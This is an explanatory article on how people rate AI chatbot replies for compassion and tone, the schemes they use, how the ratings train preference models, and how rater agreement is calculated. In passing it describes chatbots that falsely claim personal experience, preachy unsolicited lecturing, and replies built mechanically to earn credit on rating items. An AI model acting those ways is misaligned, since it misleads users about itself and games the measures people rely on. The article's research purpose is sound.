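# Rating AI responses for compassion and tone, and training preference models on the ratings

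## What raters judge and where their labels go

People who rate AI responses for compassion and tone read what a chatbot wrote and record whether it comes across as compassionate, neutral, preachy, insensitive or somewhere in between. Researchers call these people raters and their recorded judgments labels. Crowd raters do short paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and have no special training. Expert raters, such as psychiatrists, have professional training in the subject they rate. Researchers use the labels to compare language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Developers use them to train those models, so a judgment about one reply can affect how a chatbot answers many people.

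A user might write, "My dog died this morning and I have a report due at noon. Can you help me outline it?" Any of these replies could include the same outline.

- Compassionate: "I'm so sorry about your dog. That's a hard morning to have to write anything. Here's an outline you can fill in quickly: purpose, main findings, evidence for each, recommendation."
- Neutral: "Here's an outline for your report: purpose, main findings, evidence for each, recommendation."
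- Insensitive: "It was only a dog, and noon isn't far off, so try to focus. Here's your outline: purpose, main findings, evidence for each, recommendation."

A preachy reply might briefly lecture the user on why grief should come before work, then give the outline. The neutral reply is harder to classify. It gives the outline without mentioning the dog, and a rater could fairly mark it insensitive under a guideline that counts ignoring a feeling as insensitive.

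*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) uses a "deletion test" to separate warmth from help. Raters mentally strike out every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. All the replies above pass, because the same outline is left each time. A reply made up of condolences and advice to take the day slowly would fail. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the failing reply offers reassurance but leaves out or buries the practical steps. In scenarios where the model needed to point out a practical obstacle, the share of failing replies ranged from 0% to 37.7% across 18 models. The opposite mistake, unrequested problem-solving for someone who wanted comfort, reached 41.9%, and some models that almost never made the first mistake often made this one. A reply's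 warmth is a poor guide to its usefulness, so raters need to know which of the two to judge.

### Compassion and its neighbours

Psychologists usually treat compassion as a feeling. *Compassion* (Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, 2010) defines it as the feeling that comes from witnessing suffering and brings a wish to help. The paper defines empathy as the vicarious experience of someone else's emotion. Many researchers divide empathy into a cognitive part (understanding what the other person feels) and an affective part (resonating with it). Sympathy is concern or sorrow for someone in trouble, and Goetz and colleagues consider it closely related to compassion. They consider pity related too, but it includes the added thought that the sufferer is inferior to you.

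Warmth is broader than compassion and covers friendliness and care in general. In Goetz and colleagues' laboratory, people who sorted 150 words for positive emotions grouped warmth with compassion, kindness and tenderness. But unlike compassion, warmth doesn't require suffering, so a reply that congratulates someone on a new puppy can be warm. Tone is broader still. It is the attitude the wording conveys, whether warm, flat, preachy or dismissive, as distinct from the information in the reply.

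Researchers often overlook these distinctions. Vieten, Rubanovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of empathy and compassion*, found 503 instruments for measuring empathy or compassion, and note that people often use the two words interchangeably although the constructs differ. *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* points out that the choice of definition affects what a study measures. For example, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked participants to judge replies to ten personal accounts, half of which described good experiences. Participants rated how far each reply reflected the writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The researchers reverse-scored the last item and averaged all three into a compassion score. Under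 Goetz and colleagues' definition, good news does not evoke compassion, so for the accounts of good experiences the score presumably measured something closer to empathy or warmth.

Some elements of compassion can't be seen in writing. Vieten and colleagues cite a five-part definition that includes feeling for the sufferer and tolerating one's own discomfort, neither of which a reader can observe in a text. *More than a feeling?*, an article on compassion in health care, gives a less demanding definition that requires at least awareness of suffering and action to relieve it, and a reply can display both. For an AI response, then, the workable definition of compassion is wording that shows concern for someone's suffering and a wish to help. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) similarly study empathic communication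 rather than empathy as a trait. Empathic communication is wording that acknowledges and responds to a person's feelings so that the person may feel understood.

### Why raters judge the text

Raters judge the text mainly because it is all they have. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can observe intentions in a transcript, so a question about what the writer meant invites guesswork. A reply can read as caring whether or not the model feels anything, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating a caring tone as evidence of feeling. High ratings don't even show whether a model internally represents the user's emotional state or only reproduces the surface statistics of empathetic language, which *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) asks.

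People's feelings and wording can differ too. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted an AI partner that played someone with a trouble such as a lost job or a relative's death. How empathic participants considered themselves explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathically they wrote. The exact figure deserves some caution because a language model scored the writing and participants reported their own traits. Still, the result gives little reason to think that raters would score writing any better if they knew the writer's feelings.

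One objection to rating AI responses for compassion is that a system without feelings cannot be empathic, and its comforting words are a kind of pretence. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* answers that health care does not normally hold people to that standard, since it usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues instead that a reply that seems to share an experience is untruthful, however well written, because the system shares no experience. The objection is stronger against "I know what it's like to lose a dog", which claims a past the system does not have, than against "I'm so sorry about your dog", which is mostly convention. A rater told to score only warmth might well give the first sentence the higher score. High scores also don't establish that people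 want comfort from an AI, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found.

### The forms a label can take

In the simplest scheme, the rater reads the reply and picks one category, such as "compassionate" or "neutral". This is quick and easy to explain, but a perfunctory condolence and a tender one get the same label.

Scoring responses on a scale preserves differences of degree. The questions that Kumar and colleagues compared in 2025 used three-, five- or seven-point scales. Ariel and Laban's scale runs from 0 to 3, with a written description for each step. Scores are easy to average, but raters use the numbers differently, and some are consistently harsher than others.

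Asking raters to choose between two replies avoids that problem, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. Ovsyannikova and colleagues collected both forms: participants scored each reply for compassion and then picked the one that better addressed the writer's experience. A choice doesn't show how good the rater thought either reply was. The neutral reply about the report will probably beat the insensitive one, but the rater may think poorly of both. A choice also doesn't show how sure the rater was, because a forced guess is recorded the same way as a confident judgment. In a follow-up to their 2026 experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to pick the more empathic of two conversations that a language model had already scored. When the scores differed by one point, people picked the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance.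 They did so 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten.

With a checklist, raters look for particular features instead of giving an overall verdict. For the dog-and-report replies, they might check whether each reply mentions the dog, expresses sorrow, belittles the loss and supplies an outline. The insensitive reply would get a tick for mentioning the dog and the neutral one would not, so somebody still has to decide how much each tick counts. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) uses a very detailed checklist, with ten empathy tactics marked phrase by phrase in 593 responses. For *MATE* (2025), two annotators recorded whether each of 200 responses contained formal wording, colloquial wording, formulaic transitions or markers of agreement. Even such simple items can be hard to label consistently. The annotators' labels matched closely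 for formality but much less for agreement markers, and their reconciled labels included 51 agreement markers that an automatic word list had missed.

### From one label to a trained model

When a developer wants its chatbot to handle messages like the one about the dog well, someone first writes a guideline that explains what each label means and what to do with borderline cases (whether silence about the dog is neutral, for instance). Raters then practise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent a 90-minute session going through the rating scales, trying them on practice examples and discussing their differences. Ariel and Laban began with ten responses that both raters scored. After practising, raters work alone, often without knowing which model wrote each response.

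Suppose three raters compare the compassionate reply with the neutral one. Two prefer the compassionate reply, and the third prefers the neutral one, reasoning that somebody with a noon deadline wants only the outline. The developer has to combine the three answers into one, which is called aggregation. By majority vote, the compassionate reply wins. If the raters give scores instead, the developer usually averages them; Ariel and Laban averaged two raters' scores and had the raters discuss any case where their scores differed by two or more points. Both methods discard the third rater's reason, even though it was a good one.

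Each preference pair consists of a prompt, two replies and a label showing which reply the rater preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these pairs to train a preference model, a second program that gives any reply a score estimating how much raters would like it. The language model then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate preference model and instead trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

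A preference pair doesn't record why the rater preferred one reply. If the more compassionate reply names the user's loss but is also longer and opens with an apology, training can reinforce any of these features. Only many varied pairs can show which one the raters cared about, and a large set of pairs may still lack variety. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. A few people could write or label that many, and the model would also learn their habits.

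Labels can also be used to test a model without changing it. Ariel and Laban used their rubric only to test saved versions of one language model, OLMo-2, from successive stages of its training. On scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, 52.3% of replies failed the deletion test after the model had trained on example answers, and 13.8% failed after DPO.

A careless label does more harm in training than in testing, because training makes the error part of how the model writes. In a test, the label makes the results slightly inaccurate, and a later test can correct them. A developer who uses the same guideline for both runs a further risk. If the guideline favours effusive condolence, the model will learn to be effusive and will score higher on the test as a result.

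### Why tone is harder to label than a factual error

If a reply to the dog message gave the deadline as five o'clock, a rater could find the mistake by checking the prompt, but there is no similar way to check a judgment of tone. Jafari and colleagues describe this lack of a ground truth as a core difficulty in judging replies about mental health, where a verdict depends on the rater's theoretical outlook and the clinical context. Even after the shared calibration session, their three psychiatrists agreed less than researchers normally consider acceptable on all eight factors, including empathy. The researchers concede that longer calibration might have brought the scores closer together. But in interviews each psychiatrist explained their ratings with a coherent clinical philosophy, which suggests that they understood the instructions and disagreed about what a good reply is. The panel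 was small, but it is enough to show that training and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement.

The right tone also depends on the user, whom the rater cannot see. A clinician can draw on body language and a long history with the patient, while a rater has only a few lines of text. Kumar and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the same phrase can validate one person and patronise another. If a user mentions that their dog has died while asking for help with an urgent report, they may find a condolence kind, or they may be coping by concentrating on the report and prefer not to be reminded. In one dataset that Kumar and colleagues examined in 2025, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. Crowd raters' scores matched theirs only weakly, and experts' scores matched even less. The researchers add that crowd raters may have come slightly closer only because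 both they and the support seekers rated generously out of politeness.

Raters label a reply before its effects are known. Jafari and colleagues observe that in mental health those effects unfold over months and years. Even in the report example, a reply's value depends on whether the user finished by noon and how they felt about the exchange that evening, so a tone label is partly a prediction that nobody checks. Ariel and Laban avoid some of this by scoring a reply only against the user's stated goal, leaving aside whether some users would have liked a gentler answer. That works well for the outline. But the user stated no goal when bringing up the dog's death, so the rater has to guess whether the user mentioned it to explain the rush or because they wanted somebody to know.

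## The rating schemes and guidelines in use

A rating scheme is a set of questions about a reply, with a scale for each answer. In their 2025 comparison of human and machine raters, Kumar and colleagues used four schemes for supportive conversations: three widely cited ones (Empathetic Dialogues, EPITOME and Perceived Empathy) and their own, Lend an Ear. Companies that build chatbots also write guidelines for their own raters. Some of these cover moralising, which does not appear by name in any of the four schemes.

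### Four schemes for supportive replies

Empathetic Dialogues is the oldest scheme and has only one question about empathy. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) hired 810 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to hold 24,850 short conversations. In each one, a worker described a situation that matched one of 32 emotion words, such as "devastated" or "proud", and another responded. They trained chatbots on these conversations and had crowd raters score the chatbots' replies for empathy, relevance and fluency, from 1 (not at all) through 3 (somewhat) to 5 (very much). The empathy question was whether the replies showed understanding of the speaker's feelings.

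The researchers headed the empathy question "Empathy/Sympathy", which combines two ideas that psychologists separate. Raters may also have mixed up empathy and relevance. Replies written by people averaged 4.19 for empathy. The best chatbot, which was given an automatic guess at each conversation's topic, averaged 4.03. An otherwise similar chatbot given a guess at the speaker's emotion averaged 3.93. That gap could be chance, but the emotion guess should have helped more if raters had scored only emotional understanding. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, three experts answered the same questions. Their scores for empathy, relevance and fluency overlapped so much that the researchers doubted the value of asking all three questions.

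Later researchers kept the five-point scale but changed the question. *Emily* (2021), which presents a chatbot of that name, had an evaluator score whether the system perceived the user's emotional state and then brought out positive emotions. *EmpHi* (2022) had five volunteers rate whether the listener could imagine being in the speaker's situation. "I'm so sorry about your dog" does well on the 2018 question because it shows understanding. It should do worse on the 2021 question because it does little to cheer anyone up, and on the 2022 question a rater can only guess what the writer imagined. An empathy score of 4 therefore means something different in each of the three papers.

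Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, divided empathy into parts. They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales designed for face-to-face therapy to written exchanges on TalkLife, a peer-support network, and Reddit's mental-health forums. Raters using the scheme, EPITOME, score each part 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The examples below all respond to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

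- Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at the feeling, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong.
- Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the person feels or is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- Explorations ask about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't described. "What happened?" is weak because it is generic, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

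A reply that only gives advice, only gives facts, or tells the person to shut up scores 0 on all three parts. Sharma and colleagues wanted to help well-meaning peer supporters improve, and they left abusive replies for other software to handle.

Eight crowd raters labelled 10,143 exchanges after training by phone and feedback on practice posts. They also highlighted the words that justified each score, so anyone who doubts a label can see what the rater based it on. Raters used the middle score, "weak", far more often for emotional reactions than for interpretations. Of 7,062 replies on TalkLife, 2,945 had weak emotional reactions, but only 178 had weak interpretations. The instructions probably explain the difference. For emotional reactions, raters chose directly between a feeling the reply alluded to and one it stated. For interpretations, they answered yes or no and then ticked the form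 the understanding took, such as a paraphrase or a guess, which made the nominal three-point scale close to a yes-or-no question.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a program to apply the scheme and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers. A single empathy score would have hidden this difference, and a developer who measured empathy by likes would have concluded that asking questions was a mistake.

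Perceived Empathy mainly measures how a reply affects its recipient. The scheme comes from *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California. Participants recorded themselves describing a complex personal situation, and either another person or Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote back. The participants then rated how heard the response made them feel. In a follow-up, 1,449 raters judged the exchanges on nine seven-point scales. On six, they predicted how much the response would make the recipient feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. On the other three, they rated the response's emotional support, its practical support, and how much effort the responder had put into writing it.

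The six predictions are hard to tell apart. It is hard to invent a reply that would make somebody feel validated but not affirmed, and Kumar and colleagues found heavy overlap in the experts' answers on eight of the nine items. The effort item has a different weakness. A long, detailed letter from a person suggests effort, but a chatbot can produce one in seconds, so raters who score a chatbot's effort are probably scoring length or detail.

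Lend an Ear also records what a reply does badly. Kumar and colleagues drew on motivational interviewing (a counselling method), research into listening and doctor–patient communication, and empathy training. Raters score three merits from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much): validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding. They score three faults on the same scale: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions. For their 2026 experiment, Kumar and colleagues added the merit scores and subtracted the fault scores, so totals could range from −12 to 12.

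Raters using different schemes can score the same sentence in opposite ways. Under EPITOME, "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified" is a strong interpretation, because the writer shows understanding by describing a similar experience. A rater using Lend an Ear could mark it down for shifting the focus to the writer. If the writer is a person, either rating might be right, depending on whether the writer then returns to the other person's trouble. If the writer is a chatbot, the sentence is also untrue, and neither scheme has an item for false claims of experience.

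### Scoring the dog-and-report replies

Here is one reasonable way to score the three replies to the user whose dog died on the morning of a deadline.

| Scheme | Compassionate reply | Neutral reply | Insensitive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues, empathy item (1 to 5) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| EPITOME, total (0 to 6) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lend an Ear, merits minus faults (−12 to 12) | 5 | 0 | −6 |
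| Three-way label | Compassionate | Neutral or insensitive | Insensitive |

Under EPITOME, "I'm so sorry about your dog" scores 2 for an emotional reaction, and "That's a hard morning to have to write anything" scores 2 for an interpretation. The reply contains no exploration, so its total is 4. The neutral and insensitive replies both score 0. They also tie on the Empathetic Dialogues item, because the lowest answer, "not at all", applies both to a reply that ignores the user's feelings and to one that belittles them.

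Lend an Ear gives the two replies different totals. The insensitive reply gets the minimum of 1 for each merit. For the faults, it gets 5 for dismissing emotions, perhaps 3 for unsolicited advice ("try to focus") and 1 for self-orientation, so its total is 3 − 9 = −6. The neutral reply gets 1 on every item, for a total of 0. A rater who considers silence about the dog mildly dismissive might raise that fault to 3, which would make the total −2. Under the three-way label, the same disagreement changes the rating from neutral to insensitive.

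The outline doesn't raise any of the numerical scores, though it doesn't count as unsolicited advice because the user asked for it. A reply could leave out the outline and say, "I'm so sorry about your dog. That must be heartbreaking. Are you feeling alone this morning?" It would get the full 6 under EPITOME and would probably beat the compassionate reply under Lend an Ear too. It would still fail Ariel and Laban's deletion test because it has no outline. The people who wrote the schemes designed them for conversations in which someone wants support, and this example is a reason not to use them unchanged on requests for practical help.

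### What "neutral" can mean

A rater who marks a reply neutral may mean that its wording is unemotional, that it takes no side, or that the rater couldn't decide. Suppose a user writes, "My brother skipped Mum's funeral. Was he wrong?" The reply "Yes, he was" is unemotional but takes a side, while "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. He may have had reasons you don't know about" is warm and takes no side. If the guideline doesn't define "neutral", raters could reasonably apply it to either reply.

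Some scales include scores for raters who can't decide. *E-CORE* (2023), which describes another chatbot trained for empathetic replies, defines fluency scores of 1, 3 and 5 in its instructions, and tells raters to give a 2 when they hesitate between 1 and 3 and a 4 when they hesitate between 3 and 5. A 4 can therefore mean that the reply falls between the two descriptions or that the rater couldn't tell which one fits, and nobody can tell which from the scores. The problem would be worse for tone, where raters have more to hesitate about than they do with grammar. A separate "can't tell" option would solve it.

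The middle of a numerical scale isn't necessarily neutral. On the Empathetic Dialogues scale, 3 means "somewhat", so a reply rated 3 shows some understanding. An unemotional reply belongs at the bottom of that scale, but in the middle of one that runs from insensitive to compassionate. Anyone who combines ratings from the two kinds of scale has to convert them first, and the conversion can't show which replies at the bottom of the Empathetic Dialogues scale were hurtful rather than just unemotional.

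Even with a clear definition of neutral, a single scale from insensitive to compassionate can't show that a reply is both. For example, a reply to the dog message might say, "Oh, you poor thing, I'm so sorry! Don't you worry about that big report. Here's a nice easy outline, even for today." This reply is compassionate in the ordinary sense, because it expresses sorrow and offers help. But it also talks to an adult as if to a small child, which makes it closer to what Goetz and colleagues call pity, which treats the sufferer as inferior. A rater who notices both qualities may compromise on the middle label, the same one given to the reply that never mentioned the dog.

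Averaging can also produce a neutral score when no rater chose neutral. If a developer codes insensitive as −1, neutral as 0 and compassionate as 1, one rater's "compassionate" and another's "insensitive" average to 0. Scores can cancel out in Lend an Ear's total too. A reply with the highest score on every merit and every fault totals 0 (15 minus 15), as does a reply with the lowest score on all of them (3 minus 3). Keeping the six scores separate preserves the difference. In a simpler scheme, rating warmth and respect on separate scales would help.

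Raters using separate items still have to recognise a fault. In one conversation that Kumar and colleagues examined in 2025, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." One crowd rater took this as validating emotions, another as encouraging elaboration and a third as demonstrating understanding. A fourth called it dismissive, and the experts agreed, because the line treated the person's own trouble as something everyone goes through. The raters had seen examples of each item, so a definition and a few examples were evidently not enough for a line like this.

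### Company guidelines and preachy replies

OpenAI recorded moral judgments in its models' replies before preachy chatbots became a common complaint. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They also gave each reply an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the reply expressed an opinion, expressed a moral judgment, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. No question was about warmth or the user's feelings. The closest was whether the reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant, which would presumably cover telling a grieving pet owner "It was only a dog."

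The moral-judgment question seems to have had little influence. The paper reports differences between models in following instructions, meeting constraints, being appropriate for a customer assistant and inventing facts. The remaining categories came up too rarely to show statistically significant differences. The preference model learned from the contractors' rankings of whole replies, so training penalised a moralising reply only if a contractor ranked it lower.

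The contractors' top priority also changed, from helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the instructions faithfully could therefore favour a reply at the first stage and mark it down at the second. To interpret a label properly, a reader needs to know which instructions the rater was following at the time.

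Earlier in the project, contractors judged whether each reply was "potentially harmful". OpenAI replaced that label with more specific questions because the label required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. The same objection applies to asking raters whether a reply would comfort the user.

In August 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents for a Google project called Mint, which defined "preachy" replies and had contractors score replies for preachiness.

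Preachiness and moral judgment overlap only partly, so a yes-or-no question about moral judgment is a crude measure of preachiness. If a user describes being hit by a partner, "What he did was wrong" expresses a moral judgment, and many people in that position would find it supportive. The reply that lectures the dog's owner on putting grief before work may not judge anyone, but it is preachy because the user didn't ask for the lecture and doesn't obviously need it.

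The research schemes are poorly suited to rating the lecture. Under EPITOME, it doesn't affect the score, and neither does any other advice. Raters using Lend an Ear can mark it as unsolicited advice, but that item also covers a friendly suggestion to ask for an extension. The three-way label has no obvious place for it. A developer who cares about preachiness needs a separate item with a rule for warnings. If someone who hasn't slept for two days mentions a long drive, a reply urging them not to go is also unsolicited advice, and raters who have learned to dislike lectures might penalise it.

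### Compassion for those an answer affects

The research schemes described so far concern how a reply treats its reader. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) define a compassionate model as one that consistently chooses outputs and actions that create welfare and avoid harm, and that applies this principle widely, to anyone its answers might affect. Their benchmark, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), began with 26 questions and now has 115. The scenarios include farming, wildlife management, urban planning and encounters with fictional species.

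A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply, and the score is the average. The dimensions include whether the answer considers the interests of animals that might be harmed, offers a less harmful alternative at little extra cost, gives more weight to severe suffering than to minor suffering, and cites scientific evidence about what animals can feel. An answer fails another dimension if it extends moral concern to things with no plausible basis for sentience. A model that refuses to discuss a scenario scores poorly.

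Very little of this concerns tone, and an answer written like a government report could pass every dimension. Suppose a user is upset about mice in the kitchen and asks for the quickest way to get rid of them. A soothing reply that recommends glue traps might score well on validating emotions under Lend an Ear but fail ANIMA's dimension on minimising harm. "It was only a dog" would probably score badly under both, since ANIMA has a dimension for suggesting that some animals deserve less care because of their species. But the compassionate reply about the report wouldn't score much higher on ANIMA's dimensions, because its sympathy is for the owner.

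A companion benchmark, Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty (MORU), was developed from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's 15-question test of compassion towards humans. Its questions cover vulnerable people, possible alien organisms and digital minds. In one scenario, a research team on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, must decide whether to speed up its drilling even though this would probably kill newly discovered organisms. Model judges again score the answers, this time on 16 dimensions that include respect for human autonomy. Here a compassionate answer has to account for uncertainty about whether anyone can suffer, which isn't an issue when rating a condolence.

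Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody has yet checked how well ANIMA's judge agrees with human experts. The scores also depend partly on how well a model answers questions of any kind. Ordinary training in following instructions, with no special material about animals, raised one model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. An answer that cites evidence about animal pain may pass because it is thorough. A high ANIMA score is reasonable evidence that a model brings up animals' interests when they are at stake, but no evidence that it would comfort someone whose dog has died.

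### Choices behind the questions

Developers who borrow or write a scheme have to decide whether raters should look for observable behaviour or infer something about the writer. Observable behaviour is easier to check, since a rater can point to a question or a piece of advice, as EPITOME's raters did by highlighting words. Kumar and colleagues' experts generally agreed more on items with visible markers, such as asking questions and giving advice, than on items about understanding. They agreed less on Lend an Ear's item on understanding even though it specifies paraphrase, which is visible. Raters still have to judge whether the writer understood, because repeating somebody's words doesn't prove it.

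A chatbot can also easily satisfy observable items mechanically. If it ended every message with "How are you feeling about that?", it would earn credit for exploration each time, even when the user had just explained how they felt. Raters who infer whether the question was sincere or useful can discount it, but they will disagree more often about when to do so.

Developers must also choose whether to rate the writer's words or the recipient's feelings. If the aim is to make people feel understood, the recipients' own reports are the most direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues decided against collecting them because asking people in distress to rate the support they received is difficult and carries ethical risks. They rated expressed empathy instead, and cited psychotherapy research that finds a strong correlation between expressed empathy and good outcomes. That research concerns human therapists,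 so it gives limited support to using the same measure for chatbots.

*AI can help people feel heard* found that recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI. A rater who scores only the words would give the message the same score whatever its label, but a recipient might not. Scoring only the words is better for comparing two chatbots' wording, because the label can't affect the result, but it leaves out something that matters to people when the decision is whether to offer them a chatbot for support. Perceived Empathy's outside raters fall between word-only raters and recipients, since they predict how a recipient would feel.

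Whether a scheme scores faults affects what a model can learn from its ratings. Suppose a developer pairs the neutral and insensitive replies about the report. EPITOME scores both 0, so the model learns nothing from the pair about avoiding "It was only a dog." Lend an Ear scores the neutral reply six points higher. Scoring only merits can still be sensible for coaching volunteers, who rarely set out to be cruel. Hurtful replies may also be rare from a chatbot that answers many people, but they are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

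To score faults, raters must agree on what counts as one, which depends on what the user wanted. In the Lend an Ear experiment, Kumar and colleagues instructed the AI partners to act as people who wanted to feel heard and understood, so unsolicited advice could fairly count against a reply. Perceived Empathy has an item for practical support but doesn't specify whether such support is good or bad. A developer who applies Lend an Ear to everyday chatbot requests has no instruction that establishes what the user wants. When a user says only, "My dog died this morning and I can't face work," raters have to decide whether a suggestion to call in sick is unsolicited advice or the help the user wanted.

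## How agreement between raters is calculated

If one rater reads a suggestion to call in sick as unsolicited advice and another reads it as help, they will score the same reply differently. Before using such scores, a developer needs to know how often raters differ and by how much. The standard check is to have at least two people rate the same replies without conferring, then calculate an agreement coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 usually means agreement no better than chance. Researchers use several coefficients, which can give quite different values for the same ratings.

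### Three answers from one table

Suppose two raters each label 100 replies compassionate, neutral or insensitive. Each cell shows how many replies received that combination of labels.

| | Rater 2: compassionate | Rater 2: neutral | Rater 2: insensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: compassionate | 40 | 12 | 0 | 52 |
| Rater 1: neutral | 14 | 22 | 2 | 38 |
| Rater 1: insensitive | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
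| Total | 54 | 38 | 8 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies that got the same label from both raters. Here it is 40 + 22 + 6 out of 100, or 68%. It works for any set of categories and is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would happen by chance. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) adds that agreement gets harder as the number of categories grows, so 68% on three labels is less impressive than 68% on seven.

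Cohen's kappa allows for luck. It suits two raters and categories with no order:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.68. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Rater 1 called 52% of the replies compassionate and rater 2 called 54%, so by chance they would both choose that label for 0.52 × 0.54, or 28.1%, of the replies. The same calculation gives 14.4% for neutral and 0.8% for insensitive, and Pe is the sum of the three, 0.433. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.433) / (1 − 0.433), or about 0.44.

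Weighted kappa is for ordered categories and gives partial credit for near misses. Kumar and colleagues used the quadratic version in their 2025 comparison of schemes:

κw = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

For each cell of the table, O is the observed share of replies, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the squared number of steps between the two labels. A disagreement between compassionate and neutral therefore has a weight of 1, and one between compassionate and insensitive has a weight of 4. All 32 disagreements in the table are one step apart, so the observed weighted disagreement is 0.32. By chance, 47.1% of replies would have labels one step apart and 9.6% two steps apart, for an expected weighted disagreement of about 0.854. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.32/0.854, or about 0.63. With linear weights, which don't square the distance, it would be 0.52.

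So a developer could correctly report 68%, 0.44 or 0.63. The last figure is higher than 0.44 because the raters never confused compassionate and insensitive replies. Weighting is reasonable if a near miss does little damage, but less so if the developer mainly wants to know whether silence about the dog is neutral or insensitive, because it discounts that one-step disagreement. Weighting also assumes that neutral lies between the other two labels. If raters use it to mean "takes no side", the labels have no such order and plain kappa is the better choice.

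### When nearly every reply gets the same label

A polite chatbot may produce very few replies that anyone would call cold. Suppose two raters label 100 of its replies as compassionate or not compassionate, and each calls 90 compassionate. Both call the same 84 replies compassionate and the same 4 not compassionate, so raw agreement is 88%. But they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each rater had used the two labels equally often and they had still agreed on 88 replies, kappa would have been 0.76.

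Statisticians call this a prevalence problem, and some correct for it. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* reports an adjusted coefficient, Byrt's kappa, when one category was far more common than the other. With two labels, the adjustment treats both as equally common, which would raise the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.76.

The adjusted figure is misleading if the developer wants to catch cold replies. Rater 1 marked ten replies as cold and rater 2 marked only four of those as cold, so the raters hardly agree on which replies are cold. Hayes and Krippendorff make a similar objection to an older coefficient, Bennett's S, which also equals 0.76 here. They object that rarely used categories inflate it. Kappa's low value rightly reflects the disagreement in this case, though the count of four out of ten is more informative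 than any of the coefficients.

### Any number of raters

Crowd projects seldom have two people who label everything. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several kinds of scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same reply. De is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever replies they belong to. A reply with only one rating is excluded because there is no second rating to compare with the first.

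The analyst chooses how to measure the disagreement between two ratings. Nominal alpha, for unordered labels, counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1. Interval alpha, for numerical scores with equal steps, uses the squared difference between the scores. Ordinal alpha, for ranked categories, depends on how many ratings fall between the two values.

The choice of form can change alpha considerably. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers rate twelve items with seven values missing, and nominal alpha is 0.74, ordinal alpha 0.82 and interval alpha 0.85. In an example about tone from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers judged whether 40 newspaper articles made an election challenger sound like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.76 and nominal alpha 0.48, because most of the disagreements were between adjacent categories.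 For the table of 100 replies, nominal alpha is 0.44 and interval alpha 0.63, almost the same as the two kappas.

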